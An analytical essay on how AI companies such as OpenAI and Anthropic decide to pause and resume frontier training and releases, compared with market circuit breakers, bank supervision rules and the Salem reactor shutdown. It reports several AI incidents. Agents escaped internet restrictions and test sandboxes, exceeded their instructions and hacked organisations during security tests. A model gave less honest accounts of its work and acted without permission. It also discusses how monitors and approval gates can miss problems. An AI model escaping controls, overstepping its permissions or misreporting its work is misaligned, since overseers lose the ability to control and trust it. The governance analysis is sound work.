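On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100 percent on a benchmark of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data. Staff built another test from 20 newer flaws, and experts examined how the model performed against a well-defended browser and operating system. The company based its finding on all this evidence rather than on a single score.

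In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. The finding that would have required a halt under the literal wording came four days after the largest run had restarted. It does not appear to have led to any new halt, though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The sequence has two plausible explanations. OpenAI may have acted while it was still unsure of the danger and had its safeguards ready by the time it confirmed it, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Or it may have been slow to confirm the danger while a halt would still have been costly. OpenAI writes that it spent the intervening weeks collecting more evidence, which is consistent with both. In its announcements, it attributes the conclusions only to "we", without naming who decided.

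### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert.

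If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the run continued for about two hours longer than it should have. The failure was partly technical, but the confusion suggests that staff also needed clearer instructions for when the automatic stop failed.

OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, although no published rule required it to extend the stop beyond the affected run. The company said the reason was the agent's escape. Condon reports that the wider halt came only hours after a separate disclosure on 25 September that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.

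OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap in its restrictions and had done further red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It permanently stopped training the model involved in the incident, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days, which matches the time since staff stopped the affected run. If the wider pause began on 25 September, as Condon's account suggests, it lasted six days.

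During the pause, OpenAI's red-teaming agents found ways to escape their test environments and reach the internet, and engineers fixed the flaws before training resumed. OpenAI's statement does not indicate that anyone outside the company had to approve the restart. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

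### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. In tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

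KTVU reported that researchers at the company had raised the concerns. OpenAI has not published a threshold that would have blocked the model for either problem. It treated the cancellation as separate from the September pause. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. The company hopes to train future models from the same base, so there is no restart to approve.

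The case is good evidence that test results can lead OpenAI to give up a release, but weaker evidence that the company would hold back a dangerous model that customers badly wanted. A model that misleads its users and ignores their wishes is also a poor product, and OpenAI already had a recent model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

OpenAI has since proposed that senior leaders approve training runs based on written evidence that the runs are safe. Mowshowitz lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the approvers, and would add the board and members of the technical staff. Such a system would at least make clear whose approval was missing if a run did not go ahead.

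### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was out of service for at least a week. The Trump administration wanted Anthropic to fix a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards, before the model returned. *AI #173* (2026), a newsletter written on the seventh day, argued that this condition was impossible to meet because any model that can write secure code also has skills that help an attacker. Because the government set the condition, the episode is weak evidence of how companies use their own discretion.

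On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of the month, however, Anthropic had disclosed a narrower pause. For several weeks, it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks). In July, it had reported that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had no published rule requiring it to pause training after such an incident.

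In the longest delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Dario Amodei said the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

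This pause was discretionary, although it took the form of a gate. Anthropic chose to raise the standard just before the training run was due to begin, and then had to wait because it could not meet the new standard. It has described the areas that need work but has not published a test that would show when it has done enough.

Anthropic has made other changes that would be hard to fake. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has moved dozens of employees to safety projects, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

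Even so, outsiders cannot easily check how much the delay slowed development. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose such a deception. An outside evaluator could settle the question by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with its current use of computing power. Anthropic had recently given METR access to internal data and staff for a study of how quickly the company was improving its models, so such a check seems feasible.

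METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks without progress would lose Anthropic as much improvement as twelve weeks would have in 2025. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the company can keep improving the models it has already pretrained.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

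### How often a rule forced a stop

| Decision | Trigger written in advance? | Who made the finding | Who ordered the response | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, May 2025:** stronger safeguards for Opus 4 | Yes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | The same two officers | Work did not stop |
| **OpenAI, July 2026:** access to long-running model | None known | Staff, from internal use | Not named | New tests and alignment work followed |
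| **OpenAI, July 2026:** code and tool use in research clusters | None known | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Not named | Staff cleared work case by case |
| **OpenAI, summer 2026:** two-week training pause | None known | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Not named | Stronger security and monitoring |
| **OpenAI, August 2026:** some work on Astra | Yes, but for a confirmed Critical model | OpenAI, from tests and expert assessments | Not named | Each task had to meet new controls |
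| **OpenAI, August 2026:** largest training run | Possibly the same rule | OpenAI | Not named | New requirements in place on 28 August |
| **Anthropic, August 2026:** riskier training environments | None known | Anthropic | Not named | Resumed after several weeks |
| **OpenAI, September 2026:** most capable models | For the affected run, but the automatic stop failed | Monitoring system and a human reviewer | Staff stopped the run; nobody named for the wider pause | Fixes and red-teaming; resumed 1 October |
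| **OpenAI, September 2026:** GPT-6.1 Astra | None known | OpenAI's researchers | Not named | Release cancelled |
| **Anthropic, November 2026:** pretraining delay | None known | Anthropic | Not named; Amodei announced it | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |

The table contains nine stops, excluding Opus 4, where no work stopped. In six, no known rule required the company to stop. In the other three, a written rule was or may have been relevant, but people still had to make a decision or step in by hand. There is no clear case in which a finding stopped work automatically. OpenAI's overlapping pauses in July and August could reasonably count as one decision or two, but neither count would add such a case.

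Companies have paused without a rule forcing them to, contrary to the strongest form of the argument for automatic triggers, which holds that they never will. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused again the following month. But its broadest pauses came after agents had already attacked another company or escaped their restrictions, so they offer little reassurance to people who want a rule to take effect before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's delay in November is closer to what they want, since the company says no incident preceded it.

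The count also understates what rules can achieve. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so that promise could not have forced a stop later in the year. A rule may also succeed without causing a pause, because staff build the safeguards before they need them, as with Opus 4.

### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, and the list of pauses may be incomplete. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points" to serve its mission, and some of those choices may have involved undisclosed delays.

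Cases in which executives considered a pause and rejected it are even harder to find. In August, Anthropic gave a rare explanation when it said its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Its February finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold also shows some of the reasoning, though that finding concerned whether the model needed stricter safeguards.

These missing cases matter because the reliability of human judgement depends on how often people should have stopped and didn't. Nine pauses would be a good record if executives had faced ten situations that called for one, but a terrible record if they had faced a hundred. The public could see the same nine pauses in both cases.

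Companies have reasons to keep the other cases private, since a record of warnings they overruled would embarrass them and could be used against them in court. Even actual incidents can take months to become public. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

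## Whether a met condition authorises the next step

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 ended when the company was satisfied with its own safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that some work on Astra would stay paused until it met a new security standard. A promise like that requires staff to wait until the safeguards are ready, but does not specify what they should do then.

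A company that has put the safeguards in place has met a condition for proceeding, but nobody has yet authorised it to proceed.

Once the promise ends, outsiders can no longer accuse the company of breaking its word if it continues. But an employee still can't release a model just because no rule forbids it. She needs permission from someone with the authority to release it.

### Three readings of a passed check

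Suppose the company has built filters to stop its model from helping a novice make a weapon, and the filters pass their test. Passing may be necessary for release but not sufficient. In that case, the release must still meet the company's other requirements, such as legal clearance, and the pass alone doesn't oblige anyone to act.

Passing the filter test may be enough to authorise release, if someone with authority decided beforehand that a model with working filters could be released. This is a standing authorisation, which staff can use once the model meets the condition. Or passing may only be grounds for asking someone to decide, and that person must consider the release and can still refuse.

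OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fits the last description, because the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend deployment.

A safety case sets out, with evidence, why a developer believes a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer writes the case, someone reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

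According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer making this argument has to show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why a model just below a capability threshold is safe enough to release.

### One model under four wordings

On day 0, the company holds back the model because its filters aren't good enough. On day 38, staff report that the model is alarmingly good at persuading people to do things, such as stop taking their medicine. The company's safety framework does not cover persuasion. (OpenAI's doesn't either. OpenAI has handled persuasion under other policies since April 2025.) On day 40, the filters pass their test and specialists certify S.

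| Wording of the promise | What it forbids | What it permits on day 40 | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Pause until S"** | Release before day 40 | Nothing, though the duty to stop has ended | Whoever normally approves releases |
| **"Deploy only if S"** | Release at any time without S | Nothing, though the model meets one requirement | Whoever normally approves releases, and someone to check that S still works |
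| **"May deploy once S"** | By implication, release before day 40 | Release without further approval | Anyone who wants to prevent the release |
| **"Hold until day 60, then review"** | Release before day 60, even with S | Nothing | The reviewers, on day 60 |

Under "pause until S", the chief executive can release the model on day 40 without breaking the promise. She can also hold it back because of the persuasion report, without needing a rule that says so. This is less clear if she approved the launch before the pause. The launch team may argue that her approval took effect again on day 40, and the model could then be released without anyone considering the report. The company can prevent this by stating that a pause cancels earlier approvals.

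A promise to deploy only if S lasts longer than a promise to pause until S, which ends once S is met. If users find a way around the filters on day 50, a company that promised to deploy only if S has to repair the filters or withdraw the model, while one that promised to pause until S does not. Safety cases can also lapse. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the developer has to write a new safety case once the model has improved beyond the margin that the original argument allowed for.

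"May deploy once S" lets the launch team release the model once S is met without anyone else's agreement, though it doesn't require a release. Anyone who is worried has to get the permission withdrawn. If investigating the persuasion report takes five days, the results will arrive on day 43, but the team can release the model on day 40. Staff would have two days to find someone with the power to withdraw the permission and convince that person to use it.

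"Hold until day 60, then review" makes the certification on day 40 irrelevant. If nothing else is wrong with the model, the company wastes 20 days. But in this case, the delay gives staff time to finish investigating, and the reviewers can consider persuasion because the promise doesn't limit them to S. However, the wording doesn't specify whether the hold continues during the review, so if the review takes two weeks, the company could claim that it was free to release the model from day 60. "Hold until the reviewers approve" would make clear that the hold continues.

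Only the wording "may deploy once S" authorises anybody to release the model. The closest real example is in OpenAI's legal framework, under which a model with acceptable risk "may be deployed", but the chief executive or his designee still makes the decision.

### The wording OpenAI and Anthropic use

The practices that OpenAI described in November 2026 include a promise that a model won't move from research to use by employees, or from there to customers, without a safety review. OpenAI did not write that a favourable review is enough to authorise either move.

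OpenAI wrote that it checks whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. A review can find that the protections are sufficient to control a risk without that finding being enough to authorise a release. OpenAI also did not specify whether the reviewers could hold back a model for a danger outside its framework, such as persuasion.

Anthropic has been clearer that meeting its requirements never obliges it to continue. It clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, and it used that discretion to pause in November 2026.

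Only the company has this freedom, however. The clarification gives a researcher who is worried on day 38 no power to stop anything, and it doesn't settle whether a launch may go ahead if nobody objects. A separate requirement in version 3.4 is more helpful. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why, so somebody has to make that judgement even if the safeguards work as intended.

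The end of a duty to stop is not an approval to proceed. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is far ahead of its competitors is the clearest example. The delay can end merely because the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, which leaves the model as dangerous as it was before.

OpenAI's statement on fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without people, implies that proving the work safe would not by itself entitle a company to begin. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI added that "whether and how to proceed" must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices". The passage doesn't identify who would make the democratic choice, so it would be hard to tell when they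 had made it.

### What must be true before work resumes

In August 2026, a critic of OpenAI's restarts complained that companies publish numerical thresholds for stopping but not for starting again. Frameworks typically require a company to reduce risk to an acceptable level without defining "acceptable", so the company itself decides whether it has met the condition. The critic found one real exception, RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights, but used an AI model for the literature search and may have missed others.

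OpenAI's statements support the complaint. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying its largest run would wait while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", but the company did not specify how much.

In July, OpenAI described a more concrete test that it had run several weeks earlier, before restoring limited access to its long-running model. Staff replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. The test was sensible, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced beforehand how many misses it would accept. The result also applied only where the monitoring was running, and OpenAI had deliberately left these safeguards off during the security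 evaluation in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The *Preparedness Framework* partly answers the critic by requiring staff to choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and "an efficacy threshold" for it to reach. If OpenAI published those thresholds before testing, outsiders could see whether it had changed them. But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the framework in August as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds. Anyone drafting a standard for Critical models would therefore have known which model had to meet it first.

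A model may also pass because of what another company has done. When OpenAI's advisory group assesses safeguards, it considers the existing risk from other developers' models. If a competitor released a similar model on day 39, the group might on day 40 find filters adequate that it had found inadequate a week earlier.

A safety case can put a number on acceptable risk. In their illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. It is harder to show that a model's risk is below that limit.

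Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get around the filters, and all of them fail. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded on average, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The company can therefore be fairly confident that attempts like these succeed less than once in 1,000. To get from that rate to 1 in 10 million per year, it has to estimate how many people will try to build a weapon, how skilled they are, and how often an answer from the model would lead to an attack.

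"No successes in 3,000 attempts" would be a useful restart condition because outsiders could check it, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was strict enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### A higher bar for resuming than for stopping

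Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing sets a stricter standard for resuming work than for continuing it. If the two standards were the same, a company could stop and start repeatedly even though nothing important had changed.

Suppose a company scores a model's danger from 0 to 100, pausing training when the score is above 50 and resuming when it is below 50. Test results vary a little even if the model stays the same, so six weekly tests might give scores of 52, 48, 51, 49, 53 and 47. The company would then stop and resume three times in six weeks. If the score had to fall below 40 before training resumed, the company would stop in the first week and stay stopped until staff had made a real improvement. Thermostats have a similar gap so that a heater doesn't switch on and off every few seconds.

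The gap would help even if the tests were perfectly accurate. Suppose each week of training adds 2 points to the score. A company that resumed at 49 would have to stop again within a week, but one that resumed at 40 could train for five weeks before reaching the limit. If the bars for stopping and resuming are equal, staff have a reason to do only enough safety work to get under the limit, and they will soon need to do more.

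However, a stricter restart condition makes pauses longer. It also treats similar models differently, since a model that scores 45 can continue training if it has never been paused but cannot resume if it has. This difference is defensible if the earlier failure gives the company reason to distrust the paused model's safeguards. A stricter condition may also make staff more reluctant to report a score of 52, for the reasons Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

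Alaga and Schuett do not define adequate precautions for each dangerous capability, so somebody still has to choose the thresholds equivalent to 50 and 40. The company also needs to know whether the team may restart the run once the score falls below 40 or must ask for permission first.

### A board that does not reply

On day 40, the chief executive tells the board that she intends to release the novice's model on day 45. No director replies. If the company's policy requires only that she notify the board, she can go ahead, but the board hasn't approved the release. If the policy requires the board's approval, she has to wait until the board gives it.

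Silence counts as approval only if the company has adopted a rule saying so, for example that the board consents unless it objects within five days. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework contains such a rule.

Anthropic normally informs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after the two officers have approved a Risk Report, so their silence neither approves nor delays anything. When marginal risk plays a major role, the policy requires "explicit approval" from both bodies, so silence does not count as consent. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision, but the decision stands if the board does nothing. In practice this is close to approval by silence, though it is hard to say that directors approved a decision if they did not know about it.

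Some of Anthropic's checks happen after the step they review. If the company starts using a significantly riskier model internally between Risk Reports, it discusses in the next report how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Its outside reviewers may also comment after the board has decided, although Anthropic intends to work towards having them finish before the board decides.

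A board's silence gives some reassurance if directors usually read what they receive. Suppose 10 of every 100 reports contain a serious error, and the directors read half of the reports, chosen at random, and object to every error they find. They will object to 5 reports and stay silent on the other 95, 5 of which contain an error. A report that draws no objection therefore has about a 5 percent chance of containing an error, down from 10 percent.

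Signatures from directors who had read only half the reports would be no better as evidence. But if directors had to sign, the company couldn't release the model until they did, and they would find it harder to claim afterwards that they hadn't known.

### When software takes the next step

A launch manager who learns on day 40 that the filters have passed may remember the persuasion report and ask somebody about it. That chance is lost if a script releases the model as soon as the test result changes to "pass". A programmer who turns "pause until S" into code has to specify what happens when the wait ends, and the simplest instruction is to go ahead with the release. This changes the promise to "deploy once S", perhaps without anyone having decided to change it. To avoid this, the programmer can make the script check for a separate approval and stop if it finds none.

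Similar choices arise with AI agents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists, among possible safeguards, a system that requires a person to approve an agent's actions, either by default or when a monitoring system raises a concern. If approval is required by default, the agent waits until someone responds. Under the second arrangement, the absence of a warning authorises the agent to continue, even when the monitor has missed a problem.

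Nobody could approve every action of thousands of agents, so companies will probably rely heavily on monitors. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system checks every token (a small piece of text) a model produces and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI suggests testing whether people with the right expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs.

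An agent may also fail to wait for approval. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it had gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A system that keeps the necessary password from the agent until a person releases it is therefore a stronger safeguard than an instruction to ask first.

AI systems may also produce the evidence for S. Anthropic warns that they might come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the results. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that case. A director who signs on day 40 after reading only an AI-written analysis has made a fresh decision, but she may have no independent way to know whether the filters work.

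### Licences to continue

Some critics see safety frameworks as licences to continue. They say a company writes its own tests, passes them, and presents the result as a reason nobody should object. If they are right, the differences between the four wordings matter less than they seem to, because executives will treat each of them as "may deploy once S".

Defenders of these commitments can reply that most of them only restrict the company. A company without a framework may release anything the law allows, so promising not to release a model until a condition is met doesn't give it any new permission. Anthropic has also written explicitly that it may stop even when its policy doesn't require it to.

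The defenders are right about what the promises mean, but the critics mainly worry about how people use them. After the filters pass, an employee may find it harder to get her concern taken seriously, especially if the framework doesn't cover it. Where a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can also cite its compliance as a defence.

Buhl and colleagues report a similar criticism of safety cases in other industries. Some researchers think safety cases give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence about how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

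Mowshowitz objects instead that nothing in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy seems likely to bind the company in an important way. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If outsiders agree with him, they have little reason to defer to Anthropic when it announces that it has complied. The policy would better protect the company from criticism if the public believed it was stricter than it is.

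The best evidence against the licence criticism would be a record of companies holding back models that had passed every required check. GPT-6.1 Astra may be one such model, since no published threshold required OpenAI to hold it back, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it passed all the company's reviews. Anthropic showed the same willingness to stop without a rule, though at an earlier stage, when it delayed training. It will reconsider that delay in January 2027.

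A company could also make the licence reading harder to defend by stating in its framework that passing the checks does not authorise a release, and by naming the person who decides. It could require her to explain her decision in writing and address any serious concern staff have raised, even one the framework doesn't cover. On day 40, she would have to explain what she concluded about the persuasion report before the company could release the model.

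## Automatic triggers in markets, banking, nuclear power and sanctions

AI companies have published rules for stopping work only since 2023, and none of these rules has clearly stopped anything by itself. Stock exchanges, bank supervisors, nuclear plants and the United Nations have used automatic triggers for much longer, and official inquiries and economists have studied what happened when the triggers' conditions were met.

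### Trading halts in the United States

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent. The exchanges responded by adopting circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading when prices fall by a set amount. Under the present rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day.

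Software checks the index every second and sends the message to halt trading. Nobody has to judge whether the market has fallen far enough or approve the stop or the restart.

Trading halted four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On 16 March the index crossed the 7 percent threshold one second after the market opened, too fast for a committee to meet. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, found that trading stopped promptly in all of the more than 9,000 listed securities and that prices swung less after it resumed. The index never reached the 13 percent threshold, though it came close on 16 March.

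The exchanges were judging their own rule, but an academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market. It found that the halts encouraged investors to buy the shares that had fallen hardest, although prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed.

The Chicago futures exchange CME still depended on people because it did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff listened for the halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. Some 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. The delays were probably this short because the staff were already on the call and had nothing to decide. By contrast, OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop a training run in September 2026, after its automatic stop failed.

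The exchanges needed several attempts to find a suitable threshold.

| In force from | Fall that caused the first halt | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **1988** | 250 points on the Dow, then about 12 percent | Share prices rose, so 250 points became a much smaller fall |
| **January 1997** | 350 points, then about 5.4 percent | Trading halted that October at a fall of 4.54 percent, which officials considered too small |
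| **April 1998** | 10 percent | In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes, without a halt |
| **2012** | 7 percent on the S&P 500 | After the four halts of March 2020, the working group recommended no change |

By January 1997, 250 points was less than 4 percent of the Dow, so the rule had become three times as sensitive without any change to its wording. A fixed score on an AI test could go out of date in the same way, for example if developers found better methods of getting a model to use its abilities.

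A trading halt can end after 15 minutes because its purpose is to give people time to think. An AI company that pauses a dangerous model usually has to repair something, and the end of a set period does not mean that staff have finished the repair.

### China's four-day rule

China introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 index rose or fell by 5 percent, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and at 7 percent it would stop for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, both halts took effect. On 7 January, the index fell 5 percent within 12 minutes of the opening. Trading resumed 15 minutes later and lasted about one more minute before the market closed for the day.

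The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune (2016), a spokesman said the rule was not the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

Trading halts may have what economists call a magnet effect. An investor who had planned to sell gradually over the afternoon may sell everything at once if she fears that a halt will stop her from selling later. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt.

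In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second data from China's futures market. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, which made a halt more likely too. Further falls became no more likely, and ordinary volatility remained stable. They found no such pattern in a period without the rule, even though prices then also moved far enough to have triggered it. The comparison is useful, but the rule lasted only four trading days.

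*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply near the threshold, along with data that support it. The American working group reached a different conclusion about the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. It noted that the index had continued to fall after each halt at 7 percent but had stopped short of 13 percent, so neither threshold seemed to attract prices. That is weak evidence, because the group had only four halts to study and could not observe the same days without the rule. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, which ends the day's trading, because it had no data.

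The different designs may explain some of this disagreement. After China's first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, the index has to fall another 6 percentage points, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes, so investors have less reason to rush. In October 1997, the United States also had two thresholds close together, and the second closed the market for the day. American officials thought this might have added to the selling.

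China's thresholds were also too sensitive for its market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute, noted that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times during the previous summer. Regulators could have checked this before adopting the rule. An AI company can apply a proposed threshold to its past models and training runs to see how often it would have had to stop. The rule was probably not the only cause of the market's fall, since a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was also about to expire.

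A company that sets its own threshold has little reason to rush towards it. The magnet effect is a more serious concern for the industry-wide limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. If developers expected a long pause at a common threshold, each might hurry to train or release one more model first. There is no direct evidence of this, but the Chinese case is a reason to keep the first pause short and to avoid setting the threshold for a much longer one just beyond the first.

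### Bank rules that acted too late

According to critics, American bank supervisors had too much discretion in the 1980s and used it to put off closing failing banks. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases in which supervisors had taken action. GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of those cases. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action when supervisors found specific unsafe practices.

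Congress passed a law that year, but it tied most of the compulsory steps to a bank's capital, roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes. Under these rules, known as prompt corrective action, a bank whose capital is too low must submit a plan to raise more. If a strict measure of its capital falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, supervisors generally have to close the bank within 90 days. They may do something else only if the bank's main supervisor and the federal deposit insurer both agree and document their reasons. Supervisors kept more discretion over problems such as bad management and risky lending.

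The rules faced their first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks whose capital fell below the required level between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for another 25 banks that failed before the rules applied to them. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that the rules might have reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

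These loss figures don't count banks that stayed out of trouble because they wanted to avoid the rules. Officials at the deposit insurer told the auditors that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, as supporters of automatic triggers would expect.

The rules took effect late because a bank's reported capital doesn't fall until the bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes 92, so its capital is 8. Borrowers stop repaying loans worth 10, but the bank's reported capital stays at 8. When the bank eventually writes off 7, it has capital of 1 and assets of 93. Its capital has dropped from 8 percent of assets to about 1 percent, so the supervisors go directly from having no duty to act to having 90 days to close the bank.

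Nearly half of the banks that failed in the crisis had been short of capital for no more than two quarters before they failed. Unpaid loans were an earlier warning sign. From 2006 onwards, they grew much faster at banks that later failed than at healthy ones.

The automatic rule relied on a measure that showed trouble late, but supervisors had the power to act sooner. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year before they failed. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or the compulsory rules applied. The auditors recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers that would force them to respond to earlier signs of trouble.

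Other reviewers also blamed the use of capital as the measure. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that supervisors had applied the rules appropriately but that a framework based on capital had inherent limits. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes replacing capital ratios with a measure based on loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. It also reports that average losses from failed banks were higher under the rules than before them, although the severity of the crisis may explain some of the increase.

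An earlier measure would produce more false alarms. The auditors built a statistical model that combined several warning signs. Some banks later failed without first triggering the rules. In early 2008, the model gave these banks an average chance of about 20 percent of failing within a year, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. If regulators closed every bank with a true 20 percent chance of failing, they would close four sound banks for each one that was going to fail. Inspecting all five closely or stopping them from making risky loans would be more sensible.

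Supervisors also told the auditors that the rules had helped state officials close failing banks, often despite "significant pressure to forbear", or give the banks more time. This supports the argument that a rule can protect an executive who has to stop a launch from similar pressure. However, some officials and an industry group said that large banks were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time.

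The auditors could compare possible warning signs with the records of 295 failed banks. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes, so they cannot yet learn which test scores tend to precede one. They can study smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but catastrophes may have different warning signs.

### The shutdown that failed at Salem

When instruments detect unsafe conditions in a nuclear reactor, an automatic system is supposed to stop the reaction without waiting for the operators. If that system fails, the cooling system may rupture or its emergency valves may stop working properly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that the reactor's core could then melt.

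On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey did not shut down automatically despite a valid signal, and operators had to stop it by hand. The investigation led the NRC to discover that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier, when an operator shut down the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. Because the reactor stopped when it should have, nobody noticed the fault, and the plant restarted without a working automatic shutdown.

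The plant's owner could not restart the reactor without approval from the NRC, which examined much more than the broken equipment before giving it. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) listed problems to resolve in operator training, maintenance, purchasing and management. It also included the plant's procedure for reviewing a shutdown, since a better review on 22 February might have exposed the fault. In a later letter, the NRC said that it had allowed the restart only after carefully examining the events, and that the owner had made specific safety commitments.

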